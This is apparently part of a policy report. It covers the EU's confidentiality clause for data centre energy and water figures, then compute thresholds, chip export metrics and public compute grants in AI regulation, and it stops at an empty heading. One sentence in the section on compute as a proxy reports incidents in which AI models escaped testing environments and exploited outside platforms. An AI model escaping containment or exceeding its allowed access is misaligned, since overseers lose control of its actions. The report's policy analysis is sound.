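In line with the directive, the European Commission's draft of December 2023 said the database would show aggregated figures for each country and for the EU. The draft had no rule for requests from journalists or residents for a single site's figures. Officials would have had to consider such requests under the EU's general laws on access to documents and environmental information.

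DIGITALEUROPE (2024), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned in its consultation response that the Commission might have to release stored data to "competitors and NGOs". It proposed a new paragraph to prevent this. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation for the journalism team Investigate Europe, found that Microsoft had proposed the same paragraph.

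The Commission adopted the industry's clause almost word for word in March 2024, as Article 5(5). Both versions require the Commission and the member states to keep the reported data confidential, classify the data as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres", and cite the same exceptions in the same two access laws. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, a joint study with Corporate Europe Observatory, shows that the recital explaining the clause also follows the industry's wording.

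The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is true of what it planned to publish, but the December draft did not forbid officials from releasing a site's figures on request. Landmark Chambers, a group of British barristers, wrote in a blog post, *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, that it had found no detailed public explanation for the change. The matching text shows who wrote the clause, but it doesn't show who persuaded the Commission to adopt it. The Commission met experts from the member states two days after the consultation closed, so a government may also have asked for secrecy.

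Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE did not get everything they asked for. The Commission did not adopt DIGITALEUROPE's requests to erase each site's data from the database within two years and to have Article 5(5) cover PUE and the other indicators that the database calculates. DIGITALEUROPE also asked the Commission to drop ten reporting items, including refrigerants and data traffic, but the final list leaves out only two, battery time and cooling capacity. Danfoss and Siemens, both members of DIGITALEUROPE, opposed some of these cuts.

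### The operators' reasons

Microsoft gave commercial and security reasons for not publishing each site's figures. Energy use and data traffic rise with demand, so the figures would show competitors which markets are "hotter" and where to invest. Attackers could use the same figures to pick out strategically important sites. Bandwidth figures would also show them how much traffic they would need to flood a site's connections and disable it. Microsoft was especially concerned about discreet sites that hold government data.

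DIGITALEUROPE added that competitors could work out a company's hardware and services from the number of server racks. The 2024 regulation does not require data centres to report rack counts, though it does require them to report floor area and server capacity.

The table matches these reasons to the main figures that operators report. Its last column follows the March 2026 draft of the EU label.

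| Reported figure | Operators' reason for secrecy | On the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | Shows competitors where demand is high and attackers which sites matter | Only through PUE |
| Data traffic and bandwidth | The same, and bandwidth shows how much traffic would overwhelm a site | No |
| Server and storage capacity | Commercially sensitive, and tenants must share it with their landlord | No |
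| Water intake | None specific | Only through WUE |
| Energy from backup generators | None specific | No |
| Renewable energy | None specific | As a share |
| Waste heat reused | None specific | Only whether the site is equipped to supply heat |

The one argument from DIGITALEUROPE that applies to every figure is that the risk grows when somebody can combine them all. That could justify withholding a few figures, but it is not a reason to stop a resident from seeing a site's water use on its own.

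The security argument is convincing for bandwidth, but less so for the other figures. Microsoft warned that traffic data "at a granularity finer than monthly" would let attackers measure the effect of an attack, but the regulation asks only for annual figures. A site's annual electricity use suggests how large it is, but so do its buildings and grid connection, which are hard to hide.

The European Commission's March 2026 draft would address much of the security problem by removing the traffic indicators from the reporting scheme and exempting sites that serve only defence and civil protection. A site that also has ordinary customers would not be exempt, so Microsoft's concern about government data remains in part. The traffic figures, which have the best case for secrecy, would no longer be in the database, but the clause would still cover the water and energy figures.

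The commercial argument depends partly on how old the figures are when they are published. Under the label timetable, figures for January to December 2026 would come out in August 2027, between eight and twenty months after the activity they cover. Competitors could still learn something from them, particularly about a site with a single large customer, whose activity would show in the electricity use. The annual total for a building with fifty tenants would reveal little about any one of them.

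Publishing only totals can also hide a site's figures from residents more effectively than from competitors. Under the regulation, averages by type or size of site are published only if the category has at least three sites, but there is no minimum number of sites for publishing a country's total energy and water use. If only two sites reported in a small country, each operator could subtract its own energy use from the national total to get its rival's exact figure, but a resident without either figure could not.

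The Commission could have kept only some items confidential. Its consultants' draft report of June 2023 had marked data stored, processed and transmitted as non-public. DIGITALEUROPE cited that list and suggested that the Commission either remove sensitive items or give guidance on which site-level data to withhold. A clause limited to the listed items would have covered the industry's most specific concerns.

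### Why the law calls for case-by-case decisions

The main legal objection to Article 5(5) is based on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty the EU joined in 2005 that gives people rights to environmental information and to a say in environmental decisions. The convention lets authorities withhold information to protect legitimate commercial interests, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and take account of the public interest in disclosure. The convention's Compliance Committee, which reviews whether governments keep to the treaty, has confirmed that a large public interest can outweigh a small commercial harm.

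Officials can hardly weigh the interests for and against disclosure in advance for every figure and every site. A data centre's water use may interest few people in a wet region but matter a great deal in a drought. In 2010, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-266/09 that the wording of the EU directive on environmental information requires authorities to balance the interests "in every particular case". Lawmakers may set general criteria to guide officials, who must still examine each request.

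The Compliance Committee reached a similar result in a case about Slovakia. The country's nuclear authority had drawn up a list of information that officials could never release, including details of the facilities that supply a power plant with raw water. The committee found that Slovakia had broken the convention by declaring whole categories of environmental information confidential, with no possibility of release.

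Part of Article 5(5) might pass this test. Its second sentence, which classes the data as commercially sensitive, could count as a general criterion if officials were still free to decide that the public interest was greater. But the first sentence requires them to keep everything confidential, so they have no such freedom. The Commission evidently reads it that way. According to Schmidt and Joyner, a senior official told national authorities in early 2025 that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all the reported information on individual sites.

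The Commission's best defence is the directive, which protects trade secrets and calls for a database that is public only in aggregated form. According to the regulation's recital, this means all reported data must stay confidential. That does not follow, because if the directive protects only trade secrets, someone has to check which figures qualify. The directive also requires operators to publish many of the same figures themselves, so those figures are not secret once published.

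The Commission also cannot easily rely on the operators' security reasons. The convention has a separate exception for public security, but Article 5(5) cites only commercial interests, as Landmark Chambers points out.

The public has a stronger right to information about emissions. Under the convention, information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment "shall be disclosed", even where commercial confidentiality would otherwise apply. This is probably because emissions leave the company's property and reach people who cannot avoid them, and those people's right to know should not depend on the company's business interests.

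It is unclear how much of the data centre database counts as information on emissions. Backup generators burn fuel on site, and operators must report the energy from these generators separately, so that figure may well count. Grid electricity causes emissions too, but at power stations that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Water intake is not an emission, so a request for that figure would depend on the ordinary balance of interests.

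Schmidt and Joyner report that ten legal scholars thought the clause could violate EU transparency rules. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the Compliance Committee and could not recall a comparable case. Journalists chose these experts, but barristers at Landmark Chambers also think the clause is inconsistent with earlier decisions. One of those barristers has represented the British government before the committee. No court or committee has yet ruled on the clause.

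### The letter and the complaint

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, to delete the clause. They called it "unlawful" in an accompanying email (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*) and wanted "full transparency" about the sites' environmental impact (Pacheco, 2026, *MEPs accuse EU of copy-pasting Microsoft lobbying into data centre law*). The rating scheme the Commission adopted in September did not provide that transparency.

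Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, spent a year trying to get the data. Its *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes requests to all 27 member states for the full set of indicators and to the Commission for a sample, and says the Commission stonewalled journalists. At the end of September, the newsroom filed a complaint with the Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee. Its *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the secrecy breaches all three of the convention's guarantees: access to information, participation in decisions and access to justice.

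According to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026), the committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint. No decision has been reported so far. The committee cannot strike down an EU regulation, so even if the complaint succeeds, the Commission would have to change the clause or an EU court would have to annul it.

The 2024 regulation does not require operators to report their carbon dioxide emissions, so Lighthouse Reports is mistaken when it supports the complaint by describing the database as a unique source of information on them. A researcher with full access would still have to estimate emissions from energy use, the share of renewable power and the local electricity mix.

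### What the labels leave out

The labels due in August 2027 will carry the first site-level figures that the EU itself publishes. The March draft amended Article 5(5) to permit their publication, but only for information on the label and "in the form in which it appears on the label". Everything else that operators report would stay confidential.

The most important omission is how much energy and water each site uses. Suppose one data centre has 20 MW of IT equipment and another has 300 MW, and both have a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 1.71. If both ran all year, their energy and water use would compare as follows.

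| | Smaller site | Larger site |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | About 210,000 MWh | About 3.2 million MWh |
| Water intake | About 300,000 m³ | About 4.5 million m³ |
| PUE class | B | B |
| WUE class | G | G |
| Size category in the 2024 regulation | Over 10 MW | Over 10 MW |

The larger site takes 15 times as much from the grid and the water supply, but both sites would get the same classes. That might not matter to a customer comparing efficiency, but a water company planning for a dry summer needs the total, and so does a resident who wants to object to an extension.

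The complaint is right that the choice of ratios over actual consumption "has no basis in technical constraints". The database calculates the ratios from total energy and total water, so the Commission could print both totals on the label without asking operators for anything more.

### How complete the data are

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that officials feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. But many operators did not report even with secrecy guaranteed. About 770 sites reported in the first round, only 36% of those eligible, which implies roughly 2,100 eligible sites. The Commission judged 80% of the reported data to be accurate and reliable. If the errors were spread evenly, the database had reliable data for about 29% of what it should cover.

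Schmidt and Joyner still cited the 36% figure in April 2026. A figure this low shows that confidentiality was not enough to make operators report. Whether even fewer would have reported without confidentiality is unknown, because Article 5(5) was in place before the first deadline.

Newer totals suggest that large gaps remain. Stanciuc gives the Commission's figures for 2025 as 20.7 TWh of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. But the Commission's December 2023 draft put the electricity use of EU data centres in 2018 at 76.8 TWh. Some of that went to sites too small to report, but the sector has grown a lot since then, so the 2025 electricity total is probably well under half of actual consumption.

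Gaps of this size also make trends hard to interpret. Stanciuc reports rises of 26% in electricity use and 52% in water use. If more operators reported than the year before, the totals would rise even if no site used more. Figures for individual sites would let researchers follow the same data centres from year to year and separate real growth from wider reporting.

### Germany's public register

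In August 2026, Germany's economics ministry opened a national register that shows the energy use and efficiency of individual data centres. An operator's figures can therefore be public in Germany even though Article 5(5) keeps the same figures confidential at EU level.

The register also has large gaps. Only 482 data centres were in it by early July, and Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch called its data grossly incomplete in an interview (Dachwitz, 2026, *Ein Armutszeugnis für die Bundesregierung*). German law also requires operators to publish their own figures, but according to Bothe nobody checks whether they do and there is no penalty if they don't. The industry association Bitkom argues that posting a notice at the data centre would be enough, but Bothe says operators don't do even that.

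The German count does little to support the fear that publicity stops operators from reporting. German operators had known since 2023 that the law called for site-level publication, yet Germany had 482 entries in mid-2026, well over half as many as the whole EU had in its first round. The comparison is rough, because Germany is one of Europe's largest data centre markets and its act covers sites from 300 kW, compared with 500 kW under the EU rules. The German sites had also reported before the ministry opened the register, so the reports due in 2027 will be the first real test of whether publicity deters operators.

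That test may end soon, because the German government plans to add an exception for business secrets to the publication duty. AlgorithmWatch says that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Bitkom have lobbied for the change by appealing to "harmonization" with EU law. The industry helped write the EU clause that is now used to argue for secrecy in Germany.

### Estimates made without official data

Outsiders have also begun to produce figures for individual data centres. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, estimates the energy use, water use and emissions of about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries. Investigate Europe and its partners spent a year collecting data from commercial sources, operators' statements, national databases, planning documents and satellite images.

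Schmidt and Joyner estimate that Europe's data centres now cause 17 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year, almost a third of it from 76 very large sites. Emissions could reach about 130 million tonnes if developers build all the roughly 800 planned projects and run them at full capacity. They consider it unlikely that all will go ahead, so the higher figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

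The project weakens the commercial case for secrecy. If journalists and two small partner organisations can estimate the energy use of thousands of sites, so can a cloud company with a bigger budget that is deciding where to invest. Article 5(5) mostly restricts people who cannot afford to make such estimates.

Estimates are a poor substitute for meter readings. Planning documents may give a site's maximum power, but an outsider has to guess how much of it the operator uses. If the guess is 80% and the true figure is 40%, the estimate is twice the real consumption. Water use is even harder to estimate, because sites of the same size can use very different amounts depending on how they are cooled. Operators that think an estimate is too high can correct it by publishing the real figure.

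### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The German register could provide the best evidence of whether publishing figures does harm. If publication discourages operators from reporting, fewer of them should report in 2027 than in 2026, while reporting in neighbouring countries stays steady. If site-level figures help attackers, sites in the register should suffer more attacks after August 2026 than similar sites elsewhere. Operators have the attack records needed to check this and could share them confidentially with a security agency.

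Commercial harm is harder to measure, because competitors will not say why they chose a location. An operator could instead show a regulator how its annual energy figure reveals a particular customer or contract. Some operators with single-customer sites could probably do this, which would justify an exception for those sites and fit the case-by-case approach that the Court of Justice requires.

Local opposition is a separate concern for companies. More than 100 groups planned protests in 15 European countries in November to demand a moratorium on new data centres, according to *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026). Publishing each site's figures could strengthen such campaigns, or weaken them where a site uses less water than its neighbours fear. Either way, a company's wish to avoid criticism is a weak reason to withhold environmental information under a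 treaty meant to help the public take part in decisions.

Bothe expects site-level figures to help customers choose efficient data centres and help planners with heating networks and the grid. Researchers could test this by checking whether buyers cite the German register in tenders and whether heat or grid companies use it to plan connections. If nobody has used it after two or three years, the main argument for publication would be the public's right to know.

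They could also compare Investigate Europe's estimates with the register's figures for the same German sites, leaving out any estimate that relied on the register. A close match would mean that secrecy hides little from a determined competitor. Large differences would mean that residents and officials are using wrong numbers when they debate data centres, although operators could then argue more plausibly that the real numbers have commercial value.

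On present evidence, each site's total energy use, water intake and backup generation should be public by default, with exceptions for operators that can show specific harm. Bandwidth should stay confidential if the Commission keeps collecting it, and tenants' server capacity should stay confidential until somebody has tested what it reveals. If Germany adopts a broad exception for business secrets, much of the evidence that could change this judgement will never be collected.

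## Whether the measures can support oversight and access decisions

A wrong PUE figure may mislead a customer or a neighbour, but an error in a measure can change somebody's legal duties when a law uses that measure to decide which AI developers must answer to a regulator or which chips a country may buy.

### Training-compute thresholds

The EU, California and New York all single out powerful models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

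| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | The model probably counts as general-purpose AI, so its provider must document it | European Commission |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks | European Commission, by delegated regulation |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer publishes a transparency report, and a safety framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million | State legislature |
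| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | State legislature |

Politicians and officials chose these numbers without waiting for a standards body. Parliament and the Council agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023, when the Commission expected that threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. California's 10²⁶ matches the figure in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commission set the lower EU threshold itself, first proposing 10²² and then raising it to 10²³ after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

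In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

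California made its threshold harder to change. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The legislature removed that power, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), and instead asked the state's Department of Technology for advice each year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, a test that few of the measures for data centres would pass.

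### How to count a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on counting. A provider may start from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds in use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how the total changes with utilisation, for this run and for a 30-day run.

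| Utilisation | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The 90-day run exceeds the EU threshold at any utilisation above 13%, but it would stay below California's even at 100%. For the 30-day run, a difference of a few percentage points in utilisation determines whether EU law presumes a systemic risk.

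The other method starts from the model. For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By the formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the 90-day run. The formula needs care when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is more sensible to count only the active ones, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and puts the model well below the threshold.

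The European Commission (2025) lets providers choose an estimation method as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An estimate made in good faith of anywhere from about 0.77 × 10²⁵ to 1.43 × 10²⁵ could therefore come from a run on either side of the threshold. This margin is tolerable when crossing the threshold only means notifying an office and answering questions, but it would be much too wide for a ban.

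Some of the uncertainty comes from the definitions:

- The guidelines refer to "GPU utilisation", which many monitoring tools define as the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy 95% of the time while reaching 40% of its peak. Putting 95% into the formula would raise the 90-day run to 7.3 × 10²⁵.
- A job that fails repeats work. With a failure every five hours and hourly checkpoints, as in the earlier goodput example, a count of operations on the chips would be about 12% higher than one based on the model's size and data. The guidelines do not settle which is right.
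- Some programs recalculate intermediate results to save memory. Providers may leave those operations out, but a hardware counter will include them.

Differences in how developers count training compute would not matter much if everybody made the same choices. *Training compute thresholds*, a set of external studies on the AI Act, calls for standardised methods and discusses how hard the totals are to verify. An ISO/IEC committee could write such a method without setting the threshold itself. This seems a better use of a formal committee than writing a speed test tied to one model.

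### What the Commission leaves out

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 samples of synthetic training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it merges two models, it adds the computing used to train each.

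But it need not count the compute used to train a "parent" model whose behaviour it transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent, which it keeps in-house, and 5 × 10²⁴ to distil a smaller model, which it sells. The smaller model may have inherited much of the parent's ability, but its count is half the threshold, so the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

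Providers can also leave out research experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which covered most research in 2025. It is unclear whether this exclusion still applies when an AI agent runs the experiments, learns the lesson and writes the next training program. Under a strict reading it would not, because no human learns the lesson, and the provider would have to count a great deal of computing that it now leaves out.

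California may soon need a way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. In November 2026 its government recommended giving the state power to cap it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A cap needs a unit of measurement, and computing spent on automated research is an obvious candidate, but no published rule explains how to count it.

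### Total processing performance

US export controls apply to chips instead of training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits in each operation

The regulation counts combined multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, which gives the same result as a chip maker's usual peak figure. Exporters use the precision that yields the highest TPP, and ignore the higher speeds that chip makers quote for data full of zeros. The H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the rate doubles while the bit length halves.

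The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, while TPP weights operations by bit length. Both choices make sense, because weighting stops a chip from escaping export controls when its maker quotes its speed at a higher precision, and equal counting lets a developer calculate the total for a finished run directly from the program. But as developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit and 4-bit training, the same chip can reach the EU threshold two or four times sooner while its TPP stays about the same.

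The first version of the measure, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links but could calculate as fast as the H100 in AI work. A year later the bureau dropped the test for links. It kept the 4,800 limit and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

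The density threshold was meant to stop companies from reaching the same total with many small, efficient chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 now needed a licence for China if its density was 5.92 or more, and a further tier covered some slower chips with a TPP of at least 2,400. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the limit. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which matters a great deal when running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, citing the bandwidth of its memory and links. This was the second time the government had found that a measure of peak arithmetic performance left out something buyers valued. It reversed its policy on the H20 that summer.

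A rule that took effect in January 2026 allows case-by-case approval of exports to China for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. The 2023 limits continued to determine which chips needed a licence. US policy has changed often, so exporters should check the current text before relying on these figures.

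Outsiders had little say in the 2022 rule before the bureau issued it. American law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult on draft rules, and from most challenges under general administrative law. The bureau took comments after issuing the rule and answered them in the 2023 revision. The government has a reason not to consult first, since buyers who see a draft can stockpile chips before it takes effect. But this also means engineers cannot point out a loophole until companies are already free to use it.

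The bureau also tried to use TPP to ration chip exports. In January 2025 it published a scheme that would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the scheme, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

TPP is easier to verify than training compute because it depends only on the chip. A laboratory can check it on a sample without access to the customer's program. However, TPP does not show what the customer does with the chip.

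### Energy records under the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office can request this record, but it is not public. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. A provider that does not know how much energy a model used may estimate it from the computing resources used, which is another reason to keep good records of its chips. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, cites this in favour of compute thresholds, because providers will have to track compute anyway.

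The law does not define what counts toward a model's energy use. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, each chip might draw 0.6 kW on its own, or 1.2 kW including its share of the server and network, at a site with a PUE of 1.2.

| What the provider counts | Energy for the run |
|---|---|
| AI chips only | 13,000 MWh |
| All IT equipment | 26,000 MWh |
| The whole site | 31,000 MWh |

A provider could defend any of the three. The figures differ by a factor of 2.4, more than the range of utilisation in the earlier table. A provider that rents its chips may also not know the site's PUE, and would then have to ask the landlord or guess.

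The Act lets the Commission settle such questions in a delegated regulation on measurement methods. It also requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for documents on energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Providers report training energy in megawatt-hours on the code's form, but may enter "N/A" if they lack key information from their supplier.

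Standards for high-risk AI systems, which the Commission did request in 2023, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026. If energy standards took as long from request to publication, the first would appear in early 2030. Until then, the AI Office will probably receive figures that it cannot compare. It should at least ask every provider which of the three boundaries it used.

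### Is training compute a good proxy?

Supporters of compute thresholds value them mainly because a developer knows roughly how many chips it will use before it switches them on, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. That delay matters more than it used to. The Governor of California cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The danger in those cases arose before release, so a rule based on tests of finished products would have applied too late.

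An outsider can also calculate an upper limit on total compute without trusting the developer. Even at full speed, it would take about 1,300 H100s to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days using 16-bit arithmetic, or about 650 using 8-bit arithmetic, so the limit depends on precision. An inspector with the invoice for the chips could rule out most companies within hours.

The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, as Slaughter and May note. Its critics have two complaints, and the remedies conflict.

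One complaint is that the 10²⁵ threshold now catches too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. France and Germany have pressed for a higher number to spare their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a revision, although it could make one without new legislation. In the United States, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected in November 2026 to a proposed federal cut-off at 10²⁵. He argued that it would burden small developers while the leading models use about 10²⁷, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise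 Costs* (EconoTimes).

Sacks is right about the gap, but "small" should be quantified. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million hours of H100 time. At $4 an hour, the price in the earlier example of a large cluster, the run costs about $28 million. A company that spends that much can afford to write to the AI Office, but it is less clear that it can afford a full programme of risk assessment and security. California addresses this more directly by combining its compute test with a revenue test, both described by the National Law Review, and keeps the heavier duties for companies with revenue over $500 million a year. Revenue is a fair guide to what a company can afford, though a well-funded laboratory with no sales could train a very dangerous model and have to file only the lighter report.

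The other complaint is that a fixed threshold leaves out capable models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the threshold may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as techniques change. Better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2023 would need about 4 × 10²³ three years later. The estimate covers progress up to 2023 and one kind of test, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but even at half that rate the model would need only about 2 × 10²⁴.

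Newer models also gain more of their ability after the main training run. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier model that was weaker at most hard tasks. If the estimate is right, ranking the two by training compute would have placed the weaker model higher.

Compute used to run a model is a harder problem. Running a language model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that answers a billion questions a day, at 300 tokens each, performs 10²⁵ operations in about five and a half months. If it also reasons for 3,000 tokens before each answer, it reaches that total in about 15 days. The longer reasoning may let the model solve problems that it previously could not, even though its training compute is unchanged.

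Raising the compute threshold would address the complaint about small developers but worsen the problem of dangerous models falling below it. Lowering it would do the reverse. Regulators could avoid this trade-off by using compute only to decide which developers to question, and basing the heavier duties on tests of what the model can do. The EU's presumption, which a provider can rebut and the Commission can extend, already works roughly like this on paper. However, it relies on the Commission to find dangerous models below the threshold, and nobody is required to notify the Commission of them.

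California is moving in the same direction. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says the state still has to work out in practice which companies to cover. The state's own recommendations go further and call for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and before release. If legislators accept them, the 10²⁶ threshold would matter less. The state has also passed laws on independent verification bodies and a registry of AI auditors, so it may soon have people to check developers' calculations. A requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 was removed from SB 53 itself before the bill passed.

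### Dividing up public computing time

Governments also use measures of computing to decide who gets access to it. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, gives researchers and companies time on its machines. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, pools time from federal laboratories and private companies. IndiaAI subsidises rented chips, and Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) runs its own machines. The table shows the main terms as of 2025.

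| Programme | Unit allocated | Minimum performance | Service terms | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Node-hours or chip-hours on a named machine | The machine's specification | No credits for free users | Machine specifications and winning projects |
| NAIRR pilot | Node-hours, chip-hours or cloud credit, depending on the partner | Varies by partner | Varies by partner | Projects and the resources they received |
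| IndiaAI | Chip-hours by model of chip | Set in the tender for suppliers | Set in the government's contracts with suppliers | Prices and numbers of chips |
| AIRR | Chip-hours on a named machine | The machine's specification | No credits for free users | Machine specifications and calls for projects |

All four rely on some form of time, but the same amount of time provides much more computing on some chips than on others. Leonardo, EuroHPC's machine in Italy, and JUPITER, its newer one in Germany, both have four AI chips in a node, but a node-hour on JUPITER provides roughly three times the peak arithmetic of one on Leonardo, so an applicant awarded 10,000 node-hours needs to know which machine they are for.

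Converting a compute grant to FLOP shows how much training it can support. EuroHPC's large-scale route for AI companies starts above 50,000 chip-hours. On chips like the H100 at 40% utilisation, that is 7 × 10²² FLOP, just under the Commission's threshold for treating a model as general-purpose AI. Reaching the systemic-risk threshold would take about 140 grants of that size. Public programmes at this scale help people adapt models and train small ones, but they are unlikely to produce a rival to the leading models unless a government concentrates its capacity on one project.

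Headline capacity is less informative than chip-hours. Isambard-AI, the largest AIRR machine, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and its builders advertise 21 exaFLOP per second (21 × 10¹⁸) of AI performance. That matches Nvidia's peak for 8-bit arithmetic on data with a pattern of zeros that the chips can skip. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic the peak is 5.4 exaFLOP per second, and a job across the whole machine at 40% utilisation would get 2.2, about a tenth of the advertised figure. The advertised figure is accurate for those conditions, but a minister who compared it with another country's 16-bit total would think Britain had about four times as much capacity as it does.

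IndiaAI's model gives a small user the clearest price. By the end of 2025 the government was advertising about 38,000 chips at an average of ₹65 an hour after subsidy. Because it buys from commercial providers, it can also write minimum specifications and penalties into their contracts, terms that a start-up renting a few dozen chips could not negotiate. Users will get compensation when a machine fails only if the government passes those terms on to them.

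None of the four allocates goodput. In the earlier example, a large job lost 18% of its chip time to failures. A researcher with a fixed grant who loses that time finishes less of the project, and has no bill to complain about as a paying customer would. A programme could correct this at little expense by returning the hours lost to hardware faults and publishing how many it returned. Publishing them would also create the public failure records that commercial contracts do not require.

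California's SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A report due on 1 January 2027 is to recommend how the state should choose users and projects, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). The report could also define grants of computing time from the start, by chip model, hours delivered and a rule for failed jobs. The EU is relying on AI factories and gigafactories, which are larger sites, to widen access for businesses and researchers, as described in IDPC's *Proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). It would face the same choices about how to define grants at those sites.

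### The EU label and the Cloud and AI Development Act

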